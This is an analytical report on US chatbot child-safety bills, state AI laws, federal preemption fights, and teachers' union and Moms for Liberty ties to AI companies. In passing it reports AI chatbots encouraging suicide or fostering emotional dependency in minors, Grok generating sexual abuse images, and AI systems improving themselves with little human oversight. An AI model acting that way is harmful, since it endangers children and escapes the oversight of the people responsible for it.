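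Critics' most immediate concern is privacy, because a company has to check everyone's age to keep children out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the revised bill still ties access to a person's real identity. It points out that millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank, and that others will give up a service rather than hand over such information. EFF is right that the checks have drawbacks, but the bill also allows any commercially reasonable method, which need not involve identity documents. A face scan would help someone without a bank account, but it raises its own privacy problems.

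Under the GUARD Act, companies and their contractors could collect only the data they needed for age checks, would have to encrypt it when sending it, and could not sell it or keep it longer than necessary. These rules would reduce the damage from a leak but could not prevent one. The committee did more for privacy by limiting the checks to companion chatbots, since most adults could then avoid them.

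Critics of the CHATBOT Act make a similar but weaker argument. *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that companies would have to collect more sensitive data and cites age verification as part of the problem. However, the original bill explicitly does not require companies to verify users' ages or collect any new information about them. The foundation still has a point about incentives, because a company that could be sued for failing to identify an obvious 12-year-old may decide that checking everyone's age is safer. The company would also need some information about parents to verify their consent.

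The objection about speech applies to both bills. Adults have a right to receive lawful speech without identifying themselves, and minors have some rights too. Cruz noted that the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites in 2025. That ruling gives the GUARD Act only limited support, because states may keep pornography from minors, whereas most of what a companion chatbot produces would be legal for a child to read in a book. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to treat it as protected at an early stage. The committee may have been preparing for a challenge when it added a clause that would preserve the rest of the GUARD Act if a court struck down one part.

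EFF objects to both bills over parental choice. It complained that the original GUARD Act "doesn’t give parents a choice", and the revised version doesn't either. The CHATBOT Act does give them one, but Mullin (2026), in EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that it imposes a single way of raising children. The criticism is partly fair, because a parent who trusts a 17-year-old to use ChatGPT unsupervised would still have to give formal consent. But the bill would not make that parent open a family account or read any conversations, so the model it imposes is fairly loose.

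A more serious problem with parental monitoring is that some children need help because of their parents. Surgo Health found that the young people most entangled with AI were more likely to have experienced violence at home. A teenager might ask a chatbot whether that violence was abuse, and under the CHATBOT Act an abusive parent with a family account could read the whole exchange. The original bill has no exception for this. One remedy would be to alert parents about suicide without disclosing the full conversation, or to alert a counselor instead.

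The HSA Coalition, which supports the bill, said that family accounts might spare children from harm, but acknowledged that even this safeguard "still rests on the vigilance of parents and family". Supporters of a ban can use the same point, since children with the least attentive parents would benefit least from parental controls.

Finally, critics say restrictions would take away useful tools. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many bills copy ineffective approaches used for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, published the report, which recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These recommendations are closer to the CHATBOT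 Act than to the GUARD Act, although the CHATBOT Act's mandatory consent goes beyond offering parents better controls.

Minors would lose little if the GUARD Act affected only commercial companion apps, but more if an unclear definition led companies to shut them out of general chatbots, as EFF feared when it read the original bill. That fear is reasonable, since Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in 2025 without any federal law requiring it. The narrower definition lowers the risk, but EFF considers it unclear at the margins, and the clause on emotional disclosures supports that view. Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating that a general chatbot does not become a companion just because a user occasionally confides in it.

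The senators also disagreed about benefits. At the August meeting, the Commerce Committee debated how long Markey's bill should allow a chatbot to remember a minor's conversations. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reported that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer memory because it could help with activities such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. The dispute was again about whether a parent should be able to waive a protection.

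### Prospects in Congress

Congress is dividing its time between the chatbot bills and a larger debate about social media. On June 29, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package of children's online safety measures. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the vote as overwhelming, but differences with the Senate's bills left it uncertain whether any of the package would become law.

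The main difference is a "duty of care", according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). This would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose this duty on social media, video games, messaging apps and video services that minors use. The bill had 75 cosponsors in August, when the Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on the same day as the CHATBOT Act. An earlier version passed the Senate 91 to 3 in the previous Congress but stalled in the House. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech", arguing that the government could use the duty to define lawful content as harmful.

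A dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws could also delay the chatbot bills, though neither bill would override much state law. The GUARD Act would leave in place state laws that protect users at least as well as it does. The CHATBOT Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and it would allow stronger state protections for children.

Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17, after the elections, that senators still hoped to pass online safety measures that year through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress almost always passes it, so lawmakers try to attach measures that might not get a vote of their own. It is unclear whether either chatbot bill will be among them. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027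 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

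## Should Congress override state AI laws?

Congress has not passed either chatbot bill, so in 2026 the only American laws written specifically for chatbots came from the states. A federal law could cancel them, and in March the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws. The AFT rejected a later proposal to do so. Moms for Liberty praised the White House plan without mentioning that part of it. Children would be better off with a federal minimum that lets states go further, because Congress has enacted nothing to replace the state laws.

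### What the state laws require

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

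New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies the same rules to children and adults. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users who express them to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

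Both laws are much milder than the GUARD Act because neither bars children from companion chatbots. In Common Sense Media's survey, a typical child spent about an hour on AI on days she used it, so the three-hour reminder would rarely reach her. It might reach the heaviest users, who are the most likely to need it. A child could avoid California's extra protections by giving a false birth date.

*White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) explains that Illinois and Nevada extended their prohibitions on unlicensed therapy to chatbots, without creating any way for a chatbot to get a license. Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counselors, psychologists and social workers. Moms for Liberty's principles include a similar ban.

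### The White House framework

The administration had already tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) called the vote a "stunning" defeat for the industry. That December, supporters also failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

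President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The president also told advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

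Child safety comes first in the framework. It says Congress should give parents "robust tools" to manage their children's privacy, screen time, accounts and exposure to content, and should require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use them. The White House did not specify how. It also proposed age checks "such as parental attestation", in which a parent vouches for the child's age. This is a much weaker test than the GUARD Act's.

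The section on children also has a warning against "open-ended liability" and ambiguous rules on content. Kraus points out that this warning is itself ambiguous enough to apply to many child-safety proposals. NetChoice, a technology trade association, had already used it to oppose an AI bill in Tennessee.

The White House wrote that "Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". It wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", not "fifty discordant ones". But it made an exception for states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gave the example of bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material.

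The meaning of "generally applicable" could decide what happens to the California and New York laws. K-12 Dive took the exception to mean that states could keep enforcing their laws protecting children on AI platforms. Kraus suggests a narrower reading, because lawyers often use the phrase for laws that apply to everyone rather than to one industry. On that reading, a state could prosecute an AI company under its ordinary law on child sexual abuse material, but Congress could override a state law aimed at companion chatbots.

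The White House's example supports the narrow reading. Another passage, which would preserve "particular laws to protect children", could support the broad reading, though it also refers to laws of general applicability. The narrow reading would also be hard to reconcile with the president's order, which told advisers not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws on child safety. Ordinary product liability law, the basis for much of the litigation over teenagers' deaths, would be more likely to survive under either reading.

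The White House also wanted to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. That would make a state ban on companion chatbots for minors harder to defend, because a company could argue that a teenager may lawfully have a friend, so a state shouldn't forbid a simulated one. The therapy laws are easier to defend on this point, because a person without a license could not lawfully do the same work.

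State rules on AI in schools would be less likely to be overridden. The framework would let states decide how they use AI in their own services, including public education. Oklahoma's opt-out law would therefore probably survive, and so would a state law based on the Moms for Liberty toolkit.

### The response from Moms for Liberty

Moms for Liberty welcomed the framework within days. In the group's *Parents First in AI*, Descovich repeated her line about parents and the keys to the AI toolbox. The group said that the White House's approach closely matched its own and that it was encouraged by the parental tools, the safeguards and the "clear limits on data collection and use".

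That was generous, because the White House asked Congress only to affirm that existing privacy protections for children apply to AI. It did not propose opt-in consent, the central demand of the group's toolkit.

The post does not mention preemption, and no later statement from Moms for Liberty about it has surfaced. That is not evidence that the group supports overriding state laws. It might have been praising the parts it liked, or it might not have settled on a view. The group wants legislatures to adopt its model bill, which gives it a reason to defend state power, but the exception for public education makes that reason less pressing.

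### The AFT and the Great American AI Act

The next attempt at preemption was bipartisan. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft ran to 269 pages (Mackie, 2026) and also included new duties for the most powerful AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it as a discussion draft that the sponsors had not yet formally introduced.

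The draft would have barred states and local governments for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In a joint statement published by the AFT, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, the president of a flight attendants' union, said, "Our response to the Great American AI Act is simple: Hard no." They argued that the bill "blocks responsible state laws" and puts companies' interests ahead of workers' rights, civil rights and children's safety.

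The draft threatened children's chatbot laws less than the statement implies. The California and New York laws mainly regulate companies that offer companions to the public, not how developers build the underlying models, so most of their rules would probably have survived. But a company keeps a chatbot from encouraging suicide partly by training the model, so it could argue that a state safety requirement regulates development. The union had a stronger case about laws aimed directly at developers, such as California's requirement that large AI companies publish their plans for managing risk.

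State lawmakers objected too. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the office of Massachusetts State Senator Michael Moore, describes a letter from legislators in 42 states, led by Moore, a Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry groups as well.

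On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only a narrower bill based on the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a set of national rules for advanced AI. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill would explicitly preserve state protections for minors, which answers much of the AFT's objection about children but not its objection about workers.

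### Arguments for one national standard

A company usually offers the same chatbot in every state. If states define companions differently or require different age checks, the company must either build several versions or apply the strictest rule everywhere, in which case California's legislature in effect makes rules for children in Texas. Small companies may not be able to afford the lawyers needed to comply, though large ones can. A national law would also protect children in states that have no chatbot law.

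In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, given for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer noted that Congress has overridden state rules before, in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. He also pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to preempt his state's AI law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) said that a patchwork of conflicting laws would hurt the country in the global AI race.

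These arguments are stronger for laws on building AI than for laws on children's chatbots. A company can comply with both the California and New York laws with one crisis protocol and one set of reminders, and telling a 14-year-old to take a break seems unlikely to slow American research. The comparison with aircraft and medicines also weakens the White House's argument. Federal agencies certify aircraft designs and approve new drugs before companies can sell them, but the framework would have Congress override states without creating a new agency to write AI rules.

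### Arguments for state laws

States can act while Congress is still debating. California and New York had rules on companion chatbots in force before either Senate committee voted on a chatbot bill. States can also try different remedies and copy those that work, which is useful because researchers know little about which protections help children. If Congress adopted a weak standard and barred states from setting stronger ones, that standard would be difficult to correct.

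Common Sense Media made a version of this case on the day the framework came out. In its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), chief executive James Steyer said that AI was changing "at breakneck speed" and that Congress could set a floor. A floor is a federal minimum that states may add protections to, whereas a ceiling prevents them from adding any.

In June, the House passed the KIDS Act, which would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the bill would override a state law only if the two conflicted, for example because a company could not obey both. It would also preserve state product liability law and any state law that gives minors "greater protection". Some senators were still suspicious. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*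 (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell said the preemption language would have prevented important lawsuits against social media companies. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, replied that its purpose was to let states pass stronger laws, a view that the Congressional Research Service's reading supports.

A federal floor would leave companies with some of the patchwork they complain about, and it would not always be clear whether a state law was stronger than the federal one. Suppose Congress required parental consent for companion chatbots and a state banned them for everyone under 16. The ban would keep more children away from them but take the decision away from parents. A court deciding whether the ban gave children "greater protection" would have to consider the same question that divides the AFT from Moms for Liberty.

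### The split on the right

Some conservative groups openly oppose the administration on this issue. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the launch of the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million that year on protecting children from AI and wanted to counter technology companies' efforts to eliminate state protections. Nine organizations have members on its policy council. Mitchell named four of them, including the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project, but not Moms for Liberty.

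Mitchell also reported that the White House had tried at least twice to kill state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida. The Family Online Safety Institute's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026) describes a Florida bill that required parental consent before minors could use companion chatbots. If the White House opposed that bill, as seems likely, it was working against a rule very close to what Moms for Liberty wants in schools.

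Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, defended the framework to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, by pointing to the controls it would give parents. Child-safety advocates told the site they feared what it would do to state laws. Parental controls and state laws are compatible, so his defense does not explain why parents should have to give up state laws to get the controls.

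Other conservatives would accept preemption in return for federal child-safety protections. "Preemption is a bargain," argued The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), which said the extent of preemption should depend on how strong the federal protections are. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had drafted an AI bill that would keep any state child-safety law stronger than its own rules. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reported that by June she was negotiating with the White House to preempt state AI laws in return for progress on children's online safety bills. Even some supporters of preemption disliked the trade. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children’s Safety* (2026) warned that combining the issues could "sabotage" the debate on each.

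### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The administration has tried other routes, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and the Justice Department's task force has to persuade a court to block one. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to do this.

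Pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling, however. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI brought against it. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since Polis had wanted changes anyway.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a more balanced deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Meanwhile, states were moving ahead, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).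 Florida, for example, was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

The November elections made a ceiling on child protections less likely. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January. On November 19, Trahan called for rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would stand. Trump could still veto the rewritten bill, and the current version will expire with this Congress unless it passes first. For now, companies have to follow the California and New York laws.

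## How close is each group to AI companies and to the White House?

The AFT takes money from AI companies, has signed agreements with two of them, and is in open conflict with the Trump administration. Moms for Liberty has access to the White House and no known funding from AI companies, although it does not have to name its donors. So Weingarten's line about "us against" the money is too simple for either group. These ties are poor evidence that either group is insincere about chatbots, but they help explain what each one criticizes and what it does not.

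### The Academy and its funders

The AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), launched the National Academy for AI Instruction on July 8, 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it $23 million over five years. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. The site is a Trotskyist publication hostile to the union's leaders, but its figures add up to the announced total.

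The companies' money comes to about $2.50 a year for each AFT member, which the union could probably replace. The Academy depends more on the companies, because their money is its whole budget.

The Academy, based at the UFT's Manhattan headquarters, offers free training to AFT members, beginning with schoolteachers. It aims to train 400,000 educators, at less than $60 per educator. *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training* (THE Journal, 2025) quotes a broader goal from the launch announcement, to "transform how artificial intelligence is taught and integrated into classrooms". Weingarten put more emphasis on human control, telling Education Week that people, "not the machine", were in charge of education.

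The AFT's reasons for partnering with AI companies had a lot to do with the White House. AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) called the partnership a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and argued that the federal government had made clear it did not want the union's input. In its launch email to members, the AFT cited the administration's hostility to public education and noted that it had worked with Microsoft since 2023 through the AFL-CIO. Weingarten has said that the union approached the companies. The AFT had good reason to seek influence over the companies directly because the administration had shut it out, but it could have negotiated with them without taking their money.

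In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (December 1, 2026), Weingarten called the Academy "independent" and "educator-led". She presumably meant that the companies do not control it. It is not independent of the union, since she signed its agreement with Microsoft as president of the AFT.

*American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a compilation for union members, noted that neither the partnership contracts nor a full account of the money was public. The AFT has since published its data agreement with Microsoft, but that document does not cover the funding. Without the funding contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have any say over the courses or could withdraw their money if they disliked them.

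### The Microsoft agreement

On September 7, 2026, Microsoft became the first company to sign the AFT's privacy and safety standard. The standard, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is a 31-page contract between Microsoft and the Academy, and no school district is a party to it.

Microsoft owes its promises to the Academy directly, but a district gets new rights only if it asks for them. Microsoft must then write equivalent protections into the district's own contract. The district can enforce them by ending the contract if Microsoft fails to correct a serious breach, and by seeking whatever damages the contract or the law allows. K-12 Dive reported that districts could add the terms from November 1 without renegotiating their contracts.

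The strictest rules are about data. Microsoft may not sell student or teacher data, use it for advertising or train AI models on it, except to improve specific safety and security tools. Student data includes the prompts a child types and anything the product stores about the child. Microsoft must report a data breach to the district within 72 hours.

These rules don't cover technical records of how people use Microsoft's products, which the company may use to improve those products after removing anything that could identify a student or teacher. Sparks (2026) warned in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that AI can often identify people from supposedly anonymous data. She imagined a system linking a student's essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine to a second teacher's request for a letter to a child whose parents were divorcing. But the standard protects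 essays and prompts even after names are removed, so the technical records are probably less revealing than her example suggests.

One clause, which bears directly on the March 2026 alliance, bars Microsoft from giving users at schools companion-style features designed to simulate friendship, foster emotional dependency or keep students engaged for longer than a task requires. The clause covers only features designed for those purposes, so if a student came to rely on an ordinary homework assistant for comfort, Microsoft could argue that it had never designed the product for that. Microsoft must also evaluate its safeguards for content about suicide, self-harm and sex, and that requirement would matter more in such a case.

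### Which products it leaves out

The standard covers only generative AI that Microsoft designs and markets primarily for education and that people use through a school account. It excludes general-purpose products for productivity, communication, search, cloud computing and workplace assistance, even if schools license them. It does not protect a student who uses a general chatbot at home.

The contract doesn't name the products it excludes. The World Socialist Web Site takes the exclusion to mean Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, which schools use every day. That is a natural reading for the ordinary business versions, but the contract's compliance checklist relies on Microsoft 365's security certificates, which suggests that the contract covers at least some of Microsoft 365's features for schools. A district would be wise to get a written list of products before relying on the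 standard.

The checklist also shows that Microsoft has not finished an independent assessment of how it manages AI. Microsoft aims to finish by the end of December 2027, about two-thirds of the way through the agreement. The contract allows this, but the unfinished assessment weakens Weingarten's claim that companies in schools must make "independently certified commitments".

### How long it lasts and who can enforce it

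The agreement expires after two years, in September 2028, unless both sides renew it in writing. Microsoft can also leave on 60 days' notice. Its promise not to train models on the data it has already collected is permanent. If Microsoft leaves, terms that a district has already put in its own contract should remain in force, but a district that had not yet asked for them would lose the chance to do so.

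The Academy can expel Microsoft for a serious breach, but only after giving it reasonable time to fix the problem and consulting its senior representatives. It cannot expel Microsoft over an unfinished repair that the company is working on diligently. In an emergency, the Academy, the union or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop ongoing harm. These are real legal powers, but Weingarten's description of the agreement as "iron-clad" is too strong for a contract with a 60-day exit.

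Parents get much less. The AFT announced that the agreement "hands parents and educators control", but no parent can enforce Microsoft's promise to publish plain-language guides for families. The contract and the Moms for Liberty toolkit both treat a child's voiceprint as sensitive. The contract lets a district approve the collection of biometric data, whereas the toolkit would require a parent's consent.

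If a district or user sues the AFT or the Academy over harm arising directly from a covered Microsoft product, Microsoft will defend the case and pay any damages. Such clauses are common in business contracts. This one is sensible for the union, which did not build the product, but it makes the AFT more dependent on Microsoft's cooperation.

It is hard to know how much Microsoft gave up. Weingarten described the agreement as "hard-fought", but Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* presents the commitments as principles the company "has long championed". If the fact sheet is right, the agreement mainly turned existing policies into obligations that a district can enforce. That is still worth having, because a company can change its policies whenever it likes.

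Microsoft must also pay for a peer-reviewed study of how its products perform for different groups of students. The Academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft may not influence the findings. The industry therefore pays for the research, as Descovich wants, but does not control it, which was the AFT's concern.

### The Anthropic agreement

Anthropic signed its own version two months later. The AFT (2026) announced on November 10 that the agreement made the standard enforceable in thousands of schools. Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that the agreement took effect the same day, so it should run until November 2028.

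The main difference is how districts get the protections. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. That would remove the biggest weakness of the Microsoft deal. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's contract with Anthropic still describes a process for districts to request the terms, and it is unclear how to reconcile the two. Perhaps Anthropic will apply the terms automatically for current customers, while new ones will have to request them.

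The contract has the same exclusion for general-purpose products, so it does not govern a teenager's conversations with the ordinary version of Claude. Anthropic has offered Claude for Teachers free to verified American schoolteachers since July. The agreement therefore has little to do with children talking to chatbots and mainly protects what teachers enter about their students. That is a real concern. Sparks reported that Anthropic had to clarify in August that teachers who uploaded student work without their district's approval might break federal privacy law.

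OpenAI has apparently not signed. In September, Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to adopt the standard, according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). When she defended the agreements in December, she named only Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI's absence is the most important gap in the union's effort because the company is the Academy's second-largest funder and the defendant in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death.

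### Critics of the union's partnerships

The World Socialist Web Site argues that the AFT has made a "corporatist" pact with its own funder, and that no members voted on it. Its strongest point is about enforcement, because the Academy decides whether to expel Microsoft from the standard, and Microsoft provides more than half of the Academy's budget. If the Academy expelled Microsoft, it might lose that money. Districts can enforce their own contracts without the Academy, which limits the damage, but they would be relying on a monitor with a reason to be lenient.

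The site's claim that the harshest prohibitions impose nothing on Microsoft is less convincing. The site correctly describes the bans on automated discipline and on grading without human review as things the Academy will teach educators not to do. But Microsoft must allow meaningful human review before its AI makes decisions, and the bans on companion features and on training models with student data bind it directly. The contract also doesn't give the union any power to punish a teacher who ignores the Academy's instruction.

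Some educators reject the Academy altogether. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney (2026) compare it to Philip Morris funding courses on nicotine addiction. They argue that the companies ultimately want to replace teachers, so a union that helps them is working against its own members. The comparison is a fair warning about who benefits from the training, but it is less fair to AI itself, because there is good evidence that AI can save teachers time on lesson planning, and cigarettes have no comparable use.

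Cherkin and Champney also cite the AFT's break with the Gates Foundation as a precedent for what they want members to demand now. The AFT received almost $11 million from the foundation between 2009 and 2014. Weingarten then announced that the union was cutting ties, after members had objected to the foundation's role in teacher evaluation. The episode supports Cherkin and Champney's case that pressure can work, but it also shows that the AFT can take a donor's money and later end the relationship.

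Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten's AI Betrayal* makes a similar attack. Its writer attended an earlier AI conference that the AFT hosted with Microsoft and found it "wasn't education — it was marketing". This is one critic's account of an event held before the Academy opened. Still, a course that teaches 400,000 people to use AI with help from the companies that sell it could easily become advertising, and the AFT could better reassure its members by publishing the course materials and the funding contracts.

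In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, praised the agreement's limits on data collection and its ban on using data for training and advertising. But he said the agreement avoided the most important question, whether students should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants schools to stop using generative AI for five years while researchers study that question. The AFT answers it in a separate plan, which would keep student-facing AI out of elementary schools, but the agreement doesn't include that position.

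Golin also made the most practical of the criticisms, that the agreement leaves enforcement to schools. A rural district with 500 students probably lacks the lawyers a large city has to check whether a company is misusing data. Golin would prefer industry-wide laws that state attorneys general and families could enforce. Weingarten agrees that the standard should become law, so the two differ here mainly over whether a contract is a useful step or a distraction. But Golin went too far in claiming that there is no evidence AI products can teach children effectively, since the Stanford review found a few good results among many mixed ones.

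### The AFT's quarrels with X and the vice president

The AFT's relations with technology companies are not always friendly. In January 2026 it left X, the social media platform owned by Elon Musk, over AI-generated images of children. Weingarten later said that sexual abuse material was spreading on the site and that Grok, the platform's chatbot, was generating some of it. The union lost an audience by leaving, but X did not fund the Academy, so the decision does not show how the AFT would treat a company that pays it.

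The union's conflict with the White House is sharper. In the May commentary *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children*, Weingarten (2026) wrote that when the administration talks about the future of education, "it tells on itself."

On December 7, *Teachers unions partner with Anthropic to integrate AI into classrooms* (Cathell, 2026) reported that two of the largest teachers unions had joined with Anthropic to bring AI into public schools. At about the same time, Vice President JD Vance attacked the AFT on X. He may have been responding to the article, but the timing is the only evidence of that.

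In *Response to JD Vance's Misinformation*, Weingarten (2026) says Vance claimed that the AFT was signing a deal with an AI company to put AI in schools and that it wanted tablets in every school. She replied that the union had no such deal and could not make one because it is not a school district. She said the union's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic set rules for data in districts that already use AI, and were necessary because the administration had failed to act. She also accused the administration of promoting Alpha School, a private school model built around AI tutoring, and told Vance to ask Google to stop forcing AI features on schools that use Google Classroom.

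Weingarten is right that neither agreement requires any school to buy or use AI. Vance's claim about tablets is also hard to reconcile with Weingarten's plan to keep children off screens through second grade. But she did not mention the Academy in her reply. It exists to train teachers to use AI, and its founders wanted to see AI "integrated into classrooms". A critic could fairly say that the AFT is helping to bring AI into schools while trying to control how that happens. That is an odd charge for Vance to make, however, since the White House has also asked companies to support AI education, and Microsoft and OpenAI both signed its pledge.

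Weingarten made her most ambitious demand of the industry in her December 1 post, six days before the Examiner's article. She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems if they pose potentially catastrophic risks, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards exist. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities with little human oversight. Such a pause could stop the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. She added that she was not proposing to "walk away from" companies that accept binding safeguards, which leaves the union's partnerships in place.

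### Moms for Liberty's access to the White House

Moms for Liberty's best-documented tie to the administration is Descovich's appearance before the White House task force on AI education in December 2025. President Trump created the task force that April and chose federal officials as its members, so Descovich seems to have been a guest at that meeting, not a member. The appearance still gave the group valuable access. The AFT believed that the same administration did not want to hear from it at all.

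Treating AI like a drug would mean far more regulation than the White House has proposed, so Descovich was not flattering her hosts. By March, however, the group was praising the White House framework without mentioning its plan to override state laws. This might be ordinary politeness toward an ally, or the group might be reluctant to criticize an administration that invites it to meetings.

Moms for Liberty also signed the White House pledge on AI education. Education Week counted 68 businesses and nonprofits that had signed by July 2025. Cherkin and Champney name Roblox, Snap and Alpha School among the signers. Alpha School uses AI tutors in place of teachers for academic subjects, which Moms for Liberty's own model policy would forbid in public schools.

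Signing the pledge is weak evidence that Moms for Liberty is close to the industry, because the group is not known to have received money for it and committed to very little. But Microsoft and OpenAI, the AFT's two largest funders, also signed, so they and Moms for Liberty have publicly supported the same White House program. Either group could use that to accuse the other of hypocrisy, though the accusation would be about equally weak from either side.

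### The school board monitor

Moms for Liberty uses AI for its own campaigns. Its agenda monitor, M4L AWARE ("Agenda Watch, Alert, Respond, Engage"), covers more than 13,000 school districts, nearly every one in the country. Descovich announced it at the group's national summit on October 9, 2026. *Moms for Liberty unleashes AI watchdog on 13,000 school districts* (del Guidice, 2026) describes its purpose as giving parents advance warning of "controversial policies". It is unclear which company's AI the system uses or who paid for it.

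Descovich tied the project to an old grievance. According to Moms for Liberty, she said the Biden administration had "targeted our parents" for attending school board meetings, and that people should wait to see what parents do with timely information. The system could replace a lot of volunteer work for a group whose chapters have shrunk in some places. It could also help the group's campaign on AI by alerting parents when a board is about to approve a new chatbot or AI tutor.

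A group can warn about AI in schools and still use AI to monitor them, because the two uses are very different. The monitor reads public documents on behalf of adults, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it collects data on children or talks to them.

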